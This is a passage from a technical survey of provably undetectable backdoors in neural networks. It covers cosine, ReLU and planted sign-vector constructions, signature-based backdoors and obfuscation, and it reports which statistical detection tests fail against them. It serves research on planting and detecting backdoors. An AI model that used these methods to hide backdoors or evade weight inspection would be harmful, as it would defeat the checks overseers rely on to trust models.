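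The test in step 1 only has to work on randomly generated networks, but the algorithm at the end works on every lattice, including the hardest ones. Because one step is quantum, the lattice problem has to be hard for quantum computers. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE & Applications to Learning Gaussian Mixtures* (Gupte, 2022) removed this requirement with a direct reduction from ordinary LWE, so it is enough for a lattice problem to be hard for classical computers. It also proved hardness for mixtures with only n^ε Gaussian layers, for any constant ε > 0, where the earlier proof needed at least √n.

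This protects the key only from testers with limited time. Bruna and colleagues showed that the total variation distance between a single planted vector and a Gaussian one is above ½ when β is below 1/32. A tester with unlimited time could find the secret direction and tell that someone had planted it.

Step 1 would still hold if the trainer also trained the hidden layer, since that training is an efficient procedure. The backdoor would stay undetectable but might stop working, because gradient descent changes the g_i and nothing in the construction keeps their inner products with s near half-integers. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the key can keep working after such training.

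### Running the construction

*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) builds the cosine backdoor with two standard Python numerical libraries. The main network had 64 inputs, 1,200 hidden units and a key that changed 10 inputs, and was trained on 6,000 examples. It classified 68.8% of ordinary test inputs correctly, compared with 68.4% for a network without the backdoor.

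In the main run, the key flipped 86.9% of predictions. Collins and colleagues traced the remaining failures to their tolerance, which let the inner products differ from a half-integer by up to 0.1. When they tightened it to 0.001, the key flipped 99.8% or 99.9% of predictions, depending on how they sampled the weights.

They then ran six tests for signs of the backdoor, three on the hidden weights and three on the network's behaviour. A p-value below 0.05 would have counted as a detection. The main run gave the following results.

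| Test | What it examines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Whether the weights follow a bell curve | p = 0.394 |
| Shapiro–Wilk | The same, with a different statistic | p = 0.178 |
| Marchenko–Pastur | Eigenvalues outside the range expected of random matrices | none found |
| Raw scores | Distribution of the sums before taking the sign | p = 0.081 |
| Base rate | How often the network predicts each class | p = 0.737 |
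| Margin shape | Distribution of the network's confidence, after rescaling | p = 0.306 |

None of the tests detected the backdoor, even with the tighter tolerance. Collins and colleagues also varied the sizes of the network and the key across ten settings, with up to 128 inputs and keys that changed up to 40 of them. The smallest p-value was 0.120 for the weights and 0.076 for the behaviour. They had expected detection to become easier as the key changed a larger share of the inputs, but found no such trend. The reduction suggests that detection should instead become harder, because the underlying problem gets harder as the key changes more inputs.

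These results confirm that the software works, but they are weak evidence that the construction is secure. The tests on the weights examine single entries and eigenvalues, which should look normal according to the theory. None of the six tests uses a lattice algorithm, which a serious attacker would use to search for the key. Collins and colleagues also ran the tests on pairs of honest networks and again found no differences. That comparison checks for false alarms, but it does not establish that the tests could detect a real difference. Collins and colleagues chose their network sizes for convenience, without checking them against any known hardness threshold, and they caution that their results are no evidence that these sizes are cryptographically meaningful.

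### A sparse direction in a ReLU network

In the ReLU construction, hidden unit i computes ReLU(⟨g_i, x⟩), and the network answers +1 if the average over all units exceeds a cut-off. The honest g_i are again Gaussian. The backdoored ones are Gaussian with covariance matrix

I + θvvᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and v is a secret vector of length 1 with only k nonzero entries. This means that the variance is 1 + θ along v and 1 in every direction perpendicular to it. To draw such a vector, the trainer takes an honest one and adds √θ·a·v, where a is one more Gaussian number.

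To use the backdoor, the trainer adds λv to the input, for some number λ. If the original input has length 1 and is nearly perpendicular to v, the inner products ⟨g_i, x⟩ have variance 1 and the average ReLU output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. After the change, the variance is about 1 + λ²(1 + θ), and the average output grows in proportion to the standard deviation. If λ is large enough, the average passes the cut-off. The backdoor can only turn −1 into +1.

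Finding v is an instance of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA). Its difficulty depends on the number of inputs d, the number of hidden units t, the number of nonzero entries in v, k, and the strength θ. For d = t = 1,000,000 and k = 300, with each nonzero entry equal to ±1/√300, rough calculations give three thresholds for θ.

The simplest way to detect a planted direction is to look at the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. With unlimited data, a layer without a planted direction would have all eigenvalues equal to 1, but with as many vectors as inputs, sampling error spreads them between 0 and 4. A planted direction produces an eigenvalue above this range only when θ exceeds about √(d/t), which is 1 here.

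A tester can also use the sparsity of v. Planting v changes the covariance between any two of the 300 inputs by θ/300, while the sampling error in each covariance is about 1/√t = 0.001. The change equals the sampling error when θ = k/√t = 0.3, roughly where efficient tests begin to have a chance of detecting v.

With unlimited time, the tester can search all sets of 300 inputs for the one with the largest variance in some direction. There are about 10^1,185 such sets, so the most extreme will look unusual by chance. This sets a detection threshold of about √(k log d/t) = 0.06.

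These figures leave out constants and some logarithms, which matter even at this size. The covariance matrix has half a trillion different entries, and some of them will reach seven times the typical error by chance. Allowing for this raises the estimate for efficient tests from k/√t, which is 0.3, to k√(log d/t), which is 1.1. In this example, looking for unusually large entries may therefore be no better than looking at the largest eigenvalue. It becomes better only in larger networks, if k grows more slowly than √d.

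The threshold for exhaustive search is more reliable, and it can be checked using description length. Specifying v takes about 4,200 bits, mostly to identify the 300 inputs it involves. Knowing v shortens the description of the million vectors by about θ²/(4 ln 2) bits each when θ is small. The total reduction exceeds 4,200 bits once θ is above about 0.11, the same order of magnitude as the 0.06 threshold. At θ = 0.2, the layer has a description about 8,500 bits shorter than a layer without a planted direction would need, but finding that description appears to require an astronomically large search.

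The belief that no efficient test can close this gap rests on the planted clique problem. The problem starts with a network of n nodes in which a coin flip decides whether each pair is connected. A clique is a group of nodes that are all connected to each other. With a million nodes, the largest clique that arises by chance has fewer than 40 members. Someone may then have picked 300 nodes and connected them all. Researchers conjecture that no efficient algorithm can reliably tell whether this has happened when the planted clique is much smaller than √n, which is 1,000 here. Goldwasser and colleagues rely on earlier work that turns planted cliques into planted sparse directions.

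The stated result covers t proportional to d, k up to √d and θ up to a constant, but it cannot hold for every such choice. Suppose t = d, θ = 1 and k = d^0.4. Each input that v involves then has a variance of about 1 + d^(−0.4), while the sampling errors in all d variances stay below roughly 2√(log d/d). For large enough d, a tester can find the planted inputs by listing those with the highest sample variance. For the result to hold, either k must be close to √d or θ must shrink as the network grows.

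Even then, the backdoor does not meet the strict definition of undetectability, which allows only a negligible advantage. A tester can add up the squares of all the weights. With d = t, planting v raises the expected total by θ/√2 standard deviations, which gives the test an advantage of about 0.28θ, or nearly 0.06 at θ = 0.2. The advantage can approach zero as the network grows, but only as fast as θ does, and a negligible θ would make the key useless. The cosine construction avoids this weakness because its effect on the variance is negligible.

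### What the key is worth

An undetectable backdoor is useful only if it lets its owner do something that others can't. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that Goldwasser and colleagues never compare what the key achieves with what an outsider could achieve. They define a backdoor's strength as a ratio between the two, where a value above 1 means the key gives an advantage. For the cosine network, they report a strength below 1, an observation they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. This means an efficient outsider can find better adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to change the classifier's answer) than the key provides.

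They give no derivation, but a short calculation makes the result plausible. Suppose an outsider who doesn't know the key shifts an input by some vector r. For Gaussian g_i, the correlation between a hidden unit's values before and after the shift is exp(−2π²|r|²), where |r| is the length of r. At a length of ½, this is 0.007. The shifted input therefore produces almost unrelated features, and in many dimensions the new prediction will usually be close to a coin flip. A few random attempts should find a shift that changes the prediction. The key in the earlier example has a length of 20, which is forty times the length of this shift.

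The experiments by Collins and colleagues are consistent with this. As a control, they added randomly chosen fake keys, which flipped 49% of predictions. They took this as a sign that the backdoor responds only to the real key. But it also means that an outsider who tried four unrelated fake keys on each input would probably change the prediction for more than nine inputs out of ten.

The trainer can't fix this by choosing a much shorter key. The key has length γ, and the difference in variance that would expose the secret direction shrinks in proportion to exp(−2π²γ²), apart from a factor of γ². The same exponential describes how quickly the features become unrelated. If a key were short enough that random shifts of the same length usually left the prediction unchanged, the covariance matrix would reveal it.

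Goldwasser and colleagues argue that their key is small. They compare its length, about d^ε for a small ε, with √d, the distance within which high-dimensional geometry guarantees adversarial examples for any non-trivial classifier. But √d is only an upper limit on how much an outsider has to change an input, and much smaller changes can fool the cosine network. The owner of the key still has the advantage of reliability, because the same vector works on practically every input and the owner doesn't need to query the network first.

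The ReLU key does no better in the example. An honest layer's average output is about 0.40 times the input's length, so anyone can raise it by making the input longer. Goldwasser and colleagues require λ > 1/θ, which means a shift of at least 5 when θ = 0.2. Adding 5v to an input of length 1 raises the average to 2.22. Stretching the same input to length 6, which is also a shift of 5, raises it to 2.39 without any secret. Goldwasser and colleagues only sketch a proof for this construction and say they did not try to optimise it.

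Both keys are also easy to expose. The trainer adds the same vector to every altered input, so anyone who obtains one altered input and its original can subtract the original to recover the vector, then use it on other inputs. A backdoor based on digital signatures avoids this. Collins and colleagues add that someone with many altered inputs might find the repeated change even without the originals. For the cosine network, the leaked vector is also proof of tampering, because its inner product with every g_i is close to a half-integer. In an honest layer with at least as many units as inputs, the chance that any such sparse vector exists is vanishingly small.

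## Secrets that leave the distribution of weights almost unchanged

A tester with unlimited time could detect the direction planted in the cosine network, because honest layers have nothing like it. Bogdanov and colleagues avoid this by planting a kind of vector that nearly every honest layer already has, so the trainer's only advantage is knowing one such vector.

### Signs that make the sums cancel

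The simplest case is a single hidden unit with 100 inputs, whose weights are independent Gaussian draws with variance 1. The task is to put a plus or minus sign in front of each weight so that the total is as close to zero as possible. Random signs typically give a total about 10 away from zero. But there are about 10^30 ways to choose the signs, so the best total is probably around 10^(−29).

Finding those signs appears to be hard. The best known fast method, published by Narendra Karmarkar and Richard Karp in 1982, repeatedly replaces the two largest numbers with their difference. As the number of weights grows, its results fall further behind the best possible total. In *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices*, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2025) proved that no efficient algorithm can do much better, assuming that certain lattice problems are very hard.

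In a layer with m units, the same n signs have to make m totals small at once. These totals are the entries of Az, where A is the matrix of weights, with one row per unit, and z is the list of signs. A typical layer has signs that bring every total down to about √n·2^(−n/m), but the best known efficient algorithms only reach about √m. With 1,000 units and a million inputs, these values are about 10^(−298) and 30.

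A trainer who picks the signs first has nothing to search for:

1. Choose z by flipping n coins.
2. For each unit, draw ordinary Gaussian weights g and a small target total b. The target comes from the bell curve that honest totals follow, cut off at ±κ√n, where κ is a small number.
3. Add (b − ⟨g, z⟩)/n to each weight whose sign is plus, and subtract it from each weight whose sign is minus.

For example, let g be (0.9, −0.3, 1.2, 0.4), z be (+, −, −, +) and b be 0. The signed total of g is 0.9 + 0.3 − 1.2 + 0.4 = 0.4, so each weight moves by 0.1. The new weights are (0.8, −0.2, 1.3, 0.3), and their signed total is 0. With a million inputs, the typical shift is about 0.001 per weight.

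The key is z. Since A(x + z) = Ax + Az and Az is close to zero, the inputs x and x + z produce almost the same numbers in the first layer, and so almost the same output. The keys in the cosine and ReLU networks change the output, whereas this one keeps it almost the same when it should change. The trainer can also add a multiple of z, which could hide a grey image under static while barely changing the network's output. That could cause false matches in a system that compares images by their outputs. But the static always has the same random pattern, so the trainer can't make two pictures of their choice match.

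### Three constraints and a two-part theorem

The theorem applies to networks that meet three constraints.

- The first layer has fewer units than inputs and independent Gaussian weights, which training leaves unchanged.
- The remaining layers, taken together as a function g, neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. For some positive α and β, the distance between g(u) and g(v) is always between α and β times the distance between u and v.
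- The inputs are whole numbers from a bounded range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

Without the last constraint there would be no secret, because a layer with more inputs than units always sends some nonzero vector exactly to zero, and anyone can find one with linear algebra. But the entries of that vector are generally not whole numbers, and rounding them gives a vector that the layer no longer sends exactly to zero.

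The upper limit in the constraint on the later layers, β, keeps a tiny difference after the first layer small. The lower limit, α, prevents an outsider from finding matching outputs by exploiting a later layer. The lower limit also means that no later layer can have fewer outputs than inputs, and it rules out the ordinary ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore use the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant such as 0.01.

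The first part of the theorem, on detection, bounds the total variation distance between the complete descriptions of the honest and backdoored networks by Õ(√(m/n)), where the tilde means that logarithmic factors are left out. The bound covers the later layers too, because the trainer produces them from the first layer by the same procedure in both cases, which cannot increase the distance.

The second part is about the strength of the key, meaning the smallest output difference an efficient outsider can achieve divided by the largest difference the key produces. Ignoring constants and a small power of m, it is at least

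2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · β/α).

The planted totals are at most about √n·2^(−n/m), so Az has length at most about √(nm)·2^(−n/m). The outsider may use any two allowed inputs, whose difference can have entries larger than 1. *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) studied this wider search. Under standard lattice assumptions, no efficient algorithm can bring all the totals much below 1. Dividing 1 by the length of Az gives the formula, and the later layers can weaken the result by a factor of at most β/α.

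Depth can reduce the guaranteed strength, since each leaky ReLU with a constant of 0.01 may multiply β/α by 100. With 1,000 units and a million inputs, though, the guaranteed strength starts at about 10^296, and 32 layers with this activation would reduce it only to about 10^232 if their weight matrices added no further distortion.

### Why planting hardly changes the distribution

It might seem that the planted weights are exactly Gaussian, since the trainer draws Gaussian weights and only requires that they nearly cancel for a random z. But a layer may have many sign vectors that work, and each of them is another way for the trainer to arrive at that layer. Let N(A) be the number of sign vectors for which every total is within ±κ√n. Then

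planted density of A = honest density of A × N(A)/E[N],

where E[N] is the average of N over honest layers. Suppose half of all honest layers had 90 solutions and the other half had 110. The planted layers would come from the second half 55% of the time, and the total variation distance would be 0.05. So the distance is small if N(A) is nearly the same for almost all layers.

To measure how much N varies, Bogdanov and colleagues compute E[N²], the expected number of ordered pairs of solutions. Take two sign vectors and let ρ be the fraction of positions where they agree minus the fraction where they differ. Their totals in any unit then have correlation ρ. If one vector is a solution, this correlation raises the probability that the other is too, by a factor of at most (1 − ρ²)^(−m/2).

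For two random sign vectors, ρ is typically about 1/√n, and the factor averages roughly 1 + m/(2n). Nearly identical or nearly opposite vectors are much more strongly correlated, but they make up a tiny fraction of all pairs. They do little harm as long as κ is not too small for typical layers to have solutions. The full bound is

E[N²]/E[N]² ≤ 1 + O((m/n)·log(n/m) + e^(−Ω(m))).

The last term shrinks exponentially as the number of units grows.

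The logarithm of this ratio is the Rényi divergence between the planted and honest distributions. This measure of difference gives extra weight to outcomes that are much more common under planting. The total variation distance between the distributions is at most the square root of half the divergence. For 1,000 units and a million inputs, the leading term m/(2n) is 0.0005. N therefore varies by about 2% from layer to layer, and the distance is at most about 0.016.

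An efficient test can detect some of this difference by summing the squares of all the weights. Planting removes nearly all the variation along one of n directions in each unit, which lowers the expected sum by about m. The sum has a standard deviation of √(2mn), so the test has an advantage of about 0.28·√(m/n), or 0.009 in this example. The distance between the two distributions, estimated directly from the 2% variation in N, is also about 0.009, so even a test with unlimited time could hardly do better.

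Physicists had noticed a similar effect in other problems. Krzakala and Zdeborová (2009), in *Hiding Quiet Solutions in Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, studied how to colour the nodes of a network so that linked nodes have different colours. They coloured the nodes at random, then added links only between nodes of different colours. Up to a certain density of links, these networks have the same typical properties as networks with links placed at random. Above that density, this is no longer true, because the original colouring and its close variants outnumber all other valid colourings.

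How close the distributions get depends on m/n, the ratio of units to inputs. *Proof of the Contiguity Conjecture and Lognormal Limit for the Symmetric Perceptron* (Abbe, Li and Sly, 2021) studies weights of +1 and −1 with this ratio fixed. As the layer grows, N/E[N] approaches a lognormal distribution with a fixed spread. No test can then determine with near certainty whether a solution was planted, but the distance between the distributions doesn't go to zero. It goes to zero only if the number of inputs grows faster than the number of units.

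### The weights are no easier to compress

Because the planted weights are statistically close to ordinary ones, planting barely changes the chance that they can be compressed by a given amount. For ordinary Gaussian weights rounded to a fixed precision, the chance of saving c bits is at most 2^(−c), as it is for coin flips. Savings are measured relative to log₂(1/P(w)) bits, where P(w) is the probability of the list of weights w. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* explains the connection between code lengths and probabilities behind this bound.

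If a list's compressed length L(w) is at least c bits shorter than log₂(1/P(w)), then P(w) is at most 2^(−c)·2^(−L(w)). By Kraft's inequality, the total probability of all such lists is therefore at most 2^(−c). This argument assumes self-delimiting codes, but *Lossless Data Compression at Finite Blocklengths* (Kontoyiannis and Verdú, 2012) proved that compressed lengths are very unlikely to fall far below log₂(1/P(w)) even without that restriction.

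If planted weights are within total variation distance ε of Gaussian weights, no event can be more than ε likelier under planting. The chance that planted weights can be shortened by c bits is therefore below

2^(−c) + ε.

The bound assumes no limit on computing time, so it applies to the shortest possible program as well as to practical compressors. A seeded layer, by contrast, has a very short description that efficient compressors can't find.

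This bound alone would allow a fraction ε of planted layers to have very short descriptions, but the Rényi divergence rules that out. An event with probability p in honest layers has probability at most √(p·E[N²]/E[N]²) in planted ones. The chance of saving c bits on a planted layer is therefore at most slightly more than 2^(−c/2), or about 10^(−15) for 100 bits. Bogdanov and colleagues use the same inequality to show that solutions are as hard to find in planted layers as in honest ones.

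Even the trainer can't use the key z to shorten the description of the weights. At the smallest κ for which solutions typically exist, a Gaussian total falls within the permitted range with probability about 2^(−n/m), so knowing z saves about n/m bits per unit, or n bits over all m units. But z consists of n random signs, so writing it down also takes n bits. In the cosine network, by contrast, a key of a few thousand bits could save millions.

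The planted layer is thus as complex as it looks. The secret is that its maker knows a solution of a kind that nearly every such layer has but that outsiders cannot find efficiently. Networks of this kind with nothing planted in them also contain pairs of inputs with almost identical outputs that no efficient algorithm can find.

### How large the layer has to be

The two parts of the theorem depend on n/m in very different ways. The table ignores constants and logarithms in the theorem's formulas, as well as any loss of strength in later layers.

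| Units × inputs | Distance formula, √(m/n) | Estimated advantage of the sum-of-squares test | Strength formula, 2^(n/m)/√(nm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 × 784 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 × 20,000 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 230 |
| 1,000 × 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 0.009 | 10^296 |

Bogdanov and colleagues used a 256 × 784 layer in their main demonstration, a size at which the theorem guarantees very little. A strength below 1 does not ensure that someone with the key does better than an outsider, and a distance of 0.57 would let a tester identify a layer's source nearly four times out of five. With 1,000 units and a million inputs, the layers are hard to tell apart and the guaranteed strength is enormous.

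Such strength also requires extremely precise weights. The proof allows each weight as many digits as the cancellation needs, which is about 1,000 binary digits in the largest example. If the trainer rounded the finished weights to ordinary 32-bit numbers, the rounding errors would leave totals of around 0.00002. These are still more than a million times smaller than what the best known efficient algorithms achieve, but far from 10^296 times smaller.

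### Experiments outside the theorem's range

The demonstration used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale pictures of clothing in ten categories, each with 784 pixels. Bogdanov and colleagues trained a network to turn pictures into lists of numbers, called embeddings, that place similar items close together. They chose embeddings because a classifier would have to end in a layer with only ten outputs, which the theorem doesn't allow. A linear classifier applied to the embeddings was right about 89% of the time, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models.

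To make the change easier to see, they added a multiple of z to the pictures. They first made the pictures greyer so that no pixel would go out of range, and this lowered the accuracy to about 86.5%. In their example, the embeddings of an ankle boot and its altered version were much closer together than those of two different ankle boots. They report that the gap can reach several orders of magnitude, depending on how undetectable the backdoor has to be. They didn't estimate the total variation distance.

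That trade-off is steep for a 256 × 784 layer. The best sign vector in an honest layer of this size changes the output only about 11 times less than a random one does. For a thousandfold reduction, the trainer would have to plant a vector so good that an honest layer has one with probability below 2^(−1,600). A tester with unlimited time who found it would know it had been planted.

A separate experiment compared planted vectors with those found by three search algorithms in layers with 100 inputs. The *single input* algorithm changes only the input with the smallest weights. The *running total* algorithm goes through the inputs in order, choosing −1, 0 or +1 each time to keep the totals small. The *rounding* algorithm finds a vector that the layer maps exactly to zero and keeps only the signs of its entries. Bogdanov and colleagues ran the last two algorithms 100 times each and kept the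 best result. The figures in the table are consistent with a scale on which a random change would score about √(m/n), or 0.3 to 0.5. The last column roughly estimates what planting could achieve without going beyond what layers without a planted vector contain.

| Units | Planted vector | Single input | Running total | Rounding | Planted at the honest limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10^(−10) | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.0002 |
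| 20 | 2.6 × 10^(−10) | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10^(−10) | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.04 |

The planted vectors beat the best search results by a factor of at least 100 million because Bogdanov and colleagues set κ to about 10^(−9), far below the honest limit. An honest layer with 10 units and 100 inputs has a sign vector that meets this κ with probability about 10^(−61). At the honest limit, the planted vectors would beat the best search results by a factor of only about 130 for 10 units, 9 for 20 units and 3 for 30 units.

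These layers also have shorter descriptions than honest ones. With 30 units, knowing the key shortens the description by about 900 bits, and the key itself takes only 100 bits to write down. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that with totals this small, the layers are no longer statistically close to honest ones. They suggest that efficient tests may still be unable to detect the difference, as in the cosine network, but leave the question open.

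A trainer who makes κ too small also risks exposing the key to LLL, the lattice method that solves continuous LWE when there is no noise. In tests with up to 50 inputs and a ratio of ten inputs to three units, LLL failed to find the key as long as κ was at least 10^(−m/3), which is 10^(−5) for 15 units. Bogdanov and colleagues expect rounding errors to make LLL fail beyond 50 inputs for any κ. However, LLL can run in polynomial time with exact arithmetic, so this failure may be due more to the software than to the method.

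They also applied the D'Agostino–Pearson test, which checks whether numbers follow a bell curve, to the rows of a planted matrix with dimensions 100 and 30. Every p-value was above 0.1, so the test found nothing unusual. This is weak evidence, because the test measures only skewness and how heavy the tails are, and ignores the average. In the search experiments, the planted vector had only plus signs, so each unit's weights add up to almost exactly zero, and computing that sum would expose the key. If the signs were chosen at random, the sum would not expose it.

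### Proving who made a model

A trainer can also publish the secret z to prove that a model is theirs. Anyone can then run the model on z and on an input of all zeros and check that the outputs are almost identical, which takes two queries and no access to the weights. Since no outsider can efficiently find a vector that passes this check, producing one is strong evidence of having made the first layer.

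Once z is public, however, anyone can present it as their own. Bogdanov and colleagues propose zero-knowledge proofs, which would let the trainer prove knowledge of z without revealing it. They expect such proofs to be practical here because the check is simple.

The proof of ownership is also easy to remove. In a layer with a million inputs, randomly changing every weight by about 0.1% would shift each total by about 1, which is roughly where the hardness guarantee ends. A thief could do this with little effect on the model's ordinary outputs. The evidence covers only the first layer, so it can't show who trained the rest of the network.

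## Simple functions inside obfuscated circuits

The planted keys described so far are hidden among random numbers, and each works only in networks whose first layer stays random. Goldwasser and colleagues also built a backdoor that works in any classifier. Anyone who reads the weights may find its mechanism, but only someone with the key can activate it.

### A lock in plain view

Goldwasser and colleagues start with a simple version that uses no cryptography. The trainer divides the numbers in an input into n groups and picks a secret string of n random bits, one for each group. A small circuit beside the classifier counts the non-negative numbers in each group and checks whether the count is odd or even, as that group's bit requires. If all n groups match, the circuit overrides the classifier. An ordinary input passes this check with probability 2^(−n), and the trainer can make any input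 pass by flipping the sign of at most one number per group. But the secret string is part of the network, so anyone who reads the weights can do the same.

The full construction replaces the string with a digital signature scheme, which has a secret signing key and a public verification key. The signing key turns a message into a signature, and anyone with the verification key can check that the signature matches the message. Without the signing key, no efficient algorithm can produce a new valid signature, even after receiving signatures on many messages it selects. Such schemes exist if one-way functions exist.

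The backdoored classifier treats its input as a message w, a single bit y and a possible signature σ. If σ is a valid signature of w and y, the classifier outputs the class that y stands for. Otherwise it outputs the original classifier's answer. The owner of the signing key can choose the output by setting y and replacing σ with a signature of w and y. With 512-bit signatures, this changes at most 513 bits of the input.

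Any input on which the backdoored and original classifiers disagree must contain a valid signature, so finding such an input means forging a signature. This is infeasible even for someone who has every weight, because signature schemes are designed to stay secure when the verification key is public. Seeing a thousand altered inputs doesn't help an outsider forge another signature either, because each contains a signature that is valid for only one message.

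The verifier itself remains visible. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a verifier for lattice-based signatures needs only four layers, so adding one to a deeper network doesn't increase its depth. They expect such a network to look fairly natural but have no proof that it is undetectable to someone who examines the weights. *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues, 2024) puts cryptographic checks into transformers, the networks behind language models, but it doesn't achieve full white-box undetectability either.

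### What solvers could read in a puzzle network

The trading firm Jane Street built a harmless network of this kind as a puzzle, published all its weights, and asked people to work out what it did. The network takes a short text as input and almost always outputs 0. *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026) reports that it has 2,721 layers and that every sampled weight was a whole number. Ordinary training would not produce such weights, so solvers could see immediately that somebody had designed the network by hand.

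The last two layers were also easy to read. They compare 16 numbers, each between 0 and 255, with 16 stored targets. For a computed number v and a target t, the network evaluates

ReLU(v − t − 1) − 2·ReLU(v − t) + ReLU(v − t + 1).

For whole numbers, this is 1 if v equals t and 0 otherwise. With t = 100, for example, v = 100 gives 0 − 0 + 1 = 1, and v = 102 gives 1 − 4 + 3 = 0. The network adds the 16 results and subtracts 15, so the total is positive only if all 16 numbers match. Solvers could read the targets directly from the biases.

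Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes how a student named Alex analyzed the remaining layers. He merged redundant units until about 75,000 of the original 2 million were left, but programs that searched for a suitable input still found none. He then noticed a pattern that repeated 32 times, suspected a hash function, and confirmed with test inputs that the network computed MD5. MD5 turns a text of any length into 128 bits, and its designers intended it to be hard to reverse. Alex matched individual units to the variables of MD5 and found a bug that affected texts longer than 32 characters.

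None of this revealed which text would produce the stored targets. Alex found it by guessing, which worked only because the puzzle's designer had chosen two English words, "bitter lesson". A list of 10,000 common words, which allows 100 million pairs, did not contain both, but a longer list did. If the designer had used 128 random bits instead, guessing would have been hopeless, even though Alex would have understood the network just as well.

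A similar check can make it infeasible to tell whether a network ever outputs anything but 0. Suppose a circuit takes a 256-bit input, stretches it to 512 bits with a pseudorandom generator, and outputs 1 if the result equals a stored string r, and 0 otherwise. If the builder produced r with the generator, at least one input gives 1. If the builder chose r by flipping 512 coins, the chance that any input gives 1 is at most 2^256/2^512 = 2^(−256), so the circuit almost certainly computes the simplest possible function, 0 on every input. An efficient tester that could distinguish the two cases, even by inspecting every gate, would break the generator.

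The tester does at least see that the circuit checks for a secret. Obfuscation can hide that as well.

### What an obfuscator promises

In 2001, Boaz Barak and colleagues defined indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO. An indistinguishability obfuscator is an efficient randomised algorithm that takes a circuit C and a security parameter λ and returns a new circuit, iO(C). It must meet two conditions.

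- **Same function.** On every input, iO(C) gives the same output as C.
- **Indistinguishability.** If two circuits have the same size, the same numbers of inputs and outputs, and the same function, their obfuscated versions are computationally indistinguishable. A test's advantage must be negligible as λ grows.

An obfuscated circuit may be larger if the original was larger, so before we compare a small circuit with a big one, we have to pad the small one with gates that don't affect its output.

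Barak and colleagues also considered a stronger goal, a scrambled program that reveals nothing beyond what one could learn by running it. They proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for all circuits. iO is a weaker goal, since it only hides which of several equivalent circuits the obfuscator started from. Cryptographers have candidate constructions for iO, though these rest on less familiar assumptions than one-way functions do.

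### Two circuits that always output zero

Consider a circuit with two input bits, a and b, that computes

(a OR b) AND (a OR NOT b) AND (NOT a OR b) AND (NOT a OR NOT b).

Each of the four possible inputs makes exactly one of the brackets false, so the output is always 0. The circuit has nine gates: two NOTs, four ORs and three ANDs. The expression a AND NOT a is also always 0 and needs only two gates. If we add seven idle gates to it, the two circuits have the same size and the same function, so iO makes their obfuscated versions indistinguishable.

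The same holds for circuits of any size s. If s is large, one circuit could be the two-gate circuit with s − 2 idle gates added, and the other could check whether its input solves a scheduling problem that has no solution. Both compute the constant-zero function, which can be described in a few bytes, but this may be very hard to discover from the second circuit. After obfuscation, no efficient test can distinguish the two.

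Even without obfuscation, deciding whether a circuit always outputs zero is hard in the worst case. This means deciding whether any input makes the circuit output 1, which is the satisfiability problem. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm solves it for every circuit. Particular circuits can still be easy. Anyone can recognise the two-gate circuit, no matter how many idle gates surround it, and a program can often simplify much larger ones.

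Obfuscation makes easy cases as hard as difficult ones. Suppose an efficient test accepted most obfuscated copies of the padded two-gate circuit and rejected every circuit that outputs 1 on some input. Anyone with this test could use it to decide whether any given circuit C of the same size ever outputs 1.

1. Obfuscate C and run the test on the result.
2. If C always outputs 0, its obfuscated version is indistinguishable from that of the padded circuit, so the test accepts most of the time.
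3. If C outputs 1 on some input, so does its obfuscated version, and the test rejects it.

If no efficient randomised algorithm can solve the problem for all circuits, no such test exists. Certifying that an obfuscated circuit always outputs zero is then infeasible, even if the original circuit was as simple as possible.

*One-Way Functions and (Im)perfect Obfuscation*, by Komargodski, Moran and colleagues, uses a similar argument to build a one-way function. Let Z be a padded circuit that always outputs 0, and let f(x) be the result of obfuscating Z with x as the obfuscator's random bits. Someone who could invert f could test whether a circuit C is always zero by obfuscating C and looking for random bits that turn Z into the same obfuscated circuit. If C outputs 1 anywhere, no such bits exist. The argument fails if the obfuscator occasionally changes a circuit's function, because some random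 bits might then turn Z into a circuit that isn't always zero. The paper avoids this problem with a more elaborate function that obfuscates Z twice.

iO doesn't hide simplicity on its own, however. If P = NP, an efficient program could find the first circuit, in some fixed order, that has the same function as the one it receives. Komargodski and colleagues point out that this program would meet the definition of iO, since equivalent circuits would lead to identical results. If the order put smaller circuits first, the program would reduce every circuit for zero to a tiny one and thereby expose its simplicity. What makes the obfuscated zero hard to recognise is the combination of iO with the hardness of satisfiability.

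### Obfuscated circuits need not look random

The definition of iO compares obfuscated circuits only with each other, so it does not require them to look random. An obfuscator could attach the same million idle gates to every circuit it produced and still meet the definition, even though a file compressor would shorten the results considerably and anyone could recognise them as the work of that obfuscator. The weights of the seeded layer, by contrast, are indistinguishable from coin flips.

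Turning an obfuscated circuit into a neural network doesn't make it look random either. For bits a and b, a ReLU network can compute a AND b, the smaller of the two, as b − ReLU(b − a), and a OR b, the larger, as a + ReLU(b − a). Such a network contains many weights of exactly 1 and −1 in regular patterns, rather like the puzzle network. A tester would immediately distinguish it from a network with Gaussian weights or an ordinary trained model.

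Ankur Moitra, Elchanan Mossel and Colin Sandon used obfuscation to hide a model that is right on its training examples and wrong on everything else. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues objected that an obfuscated program doesn't look like the product of natural training. They also wrote that the guarantees of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) were too weak for white-box undetectability. Both remarks still hold if the honest models come from ordinary training.

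### Hiding a backdoor in an obfuscated network

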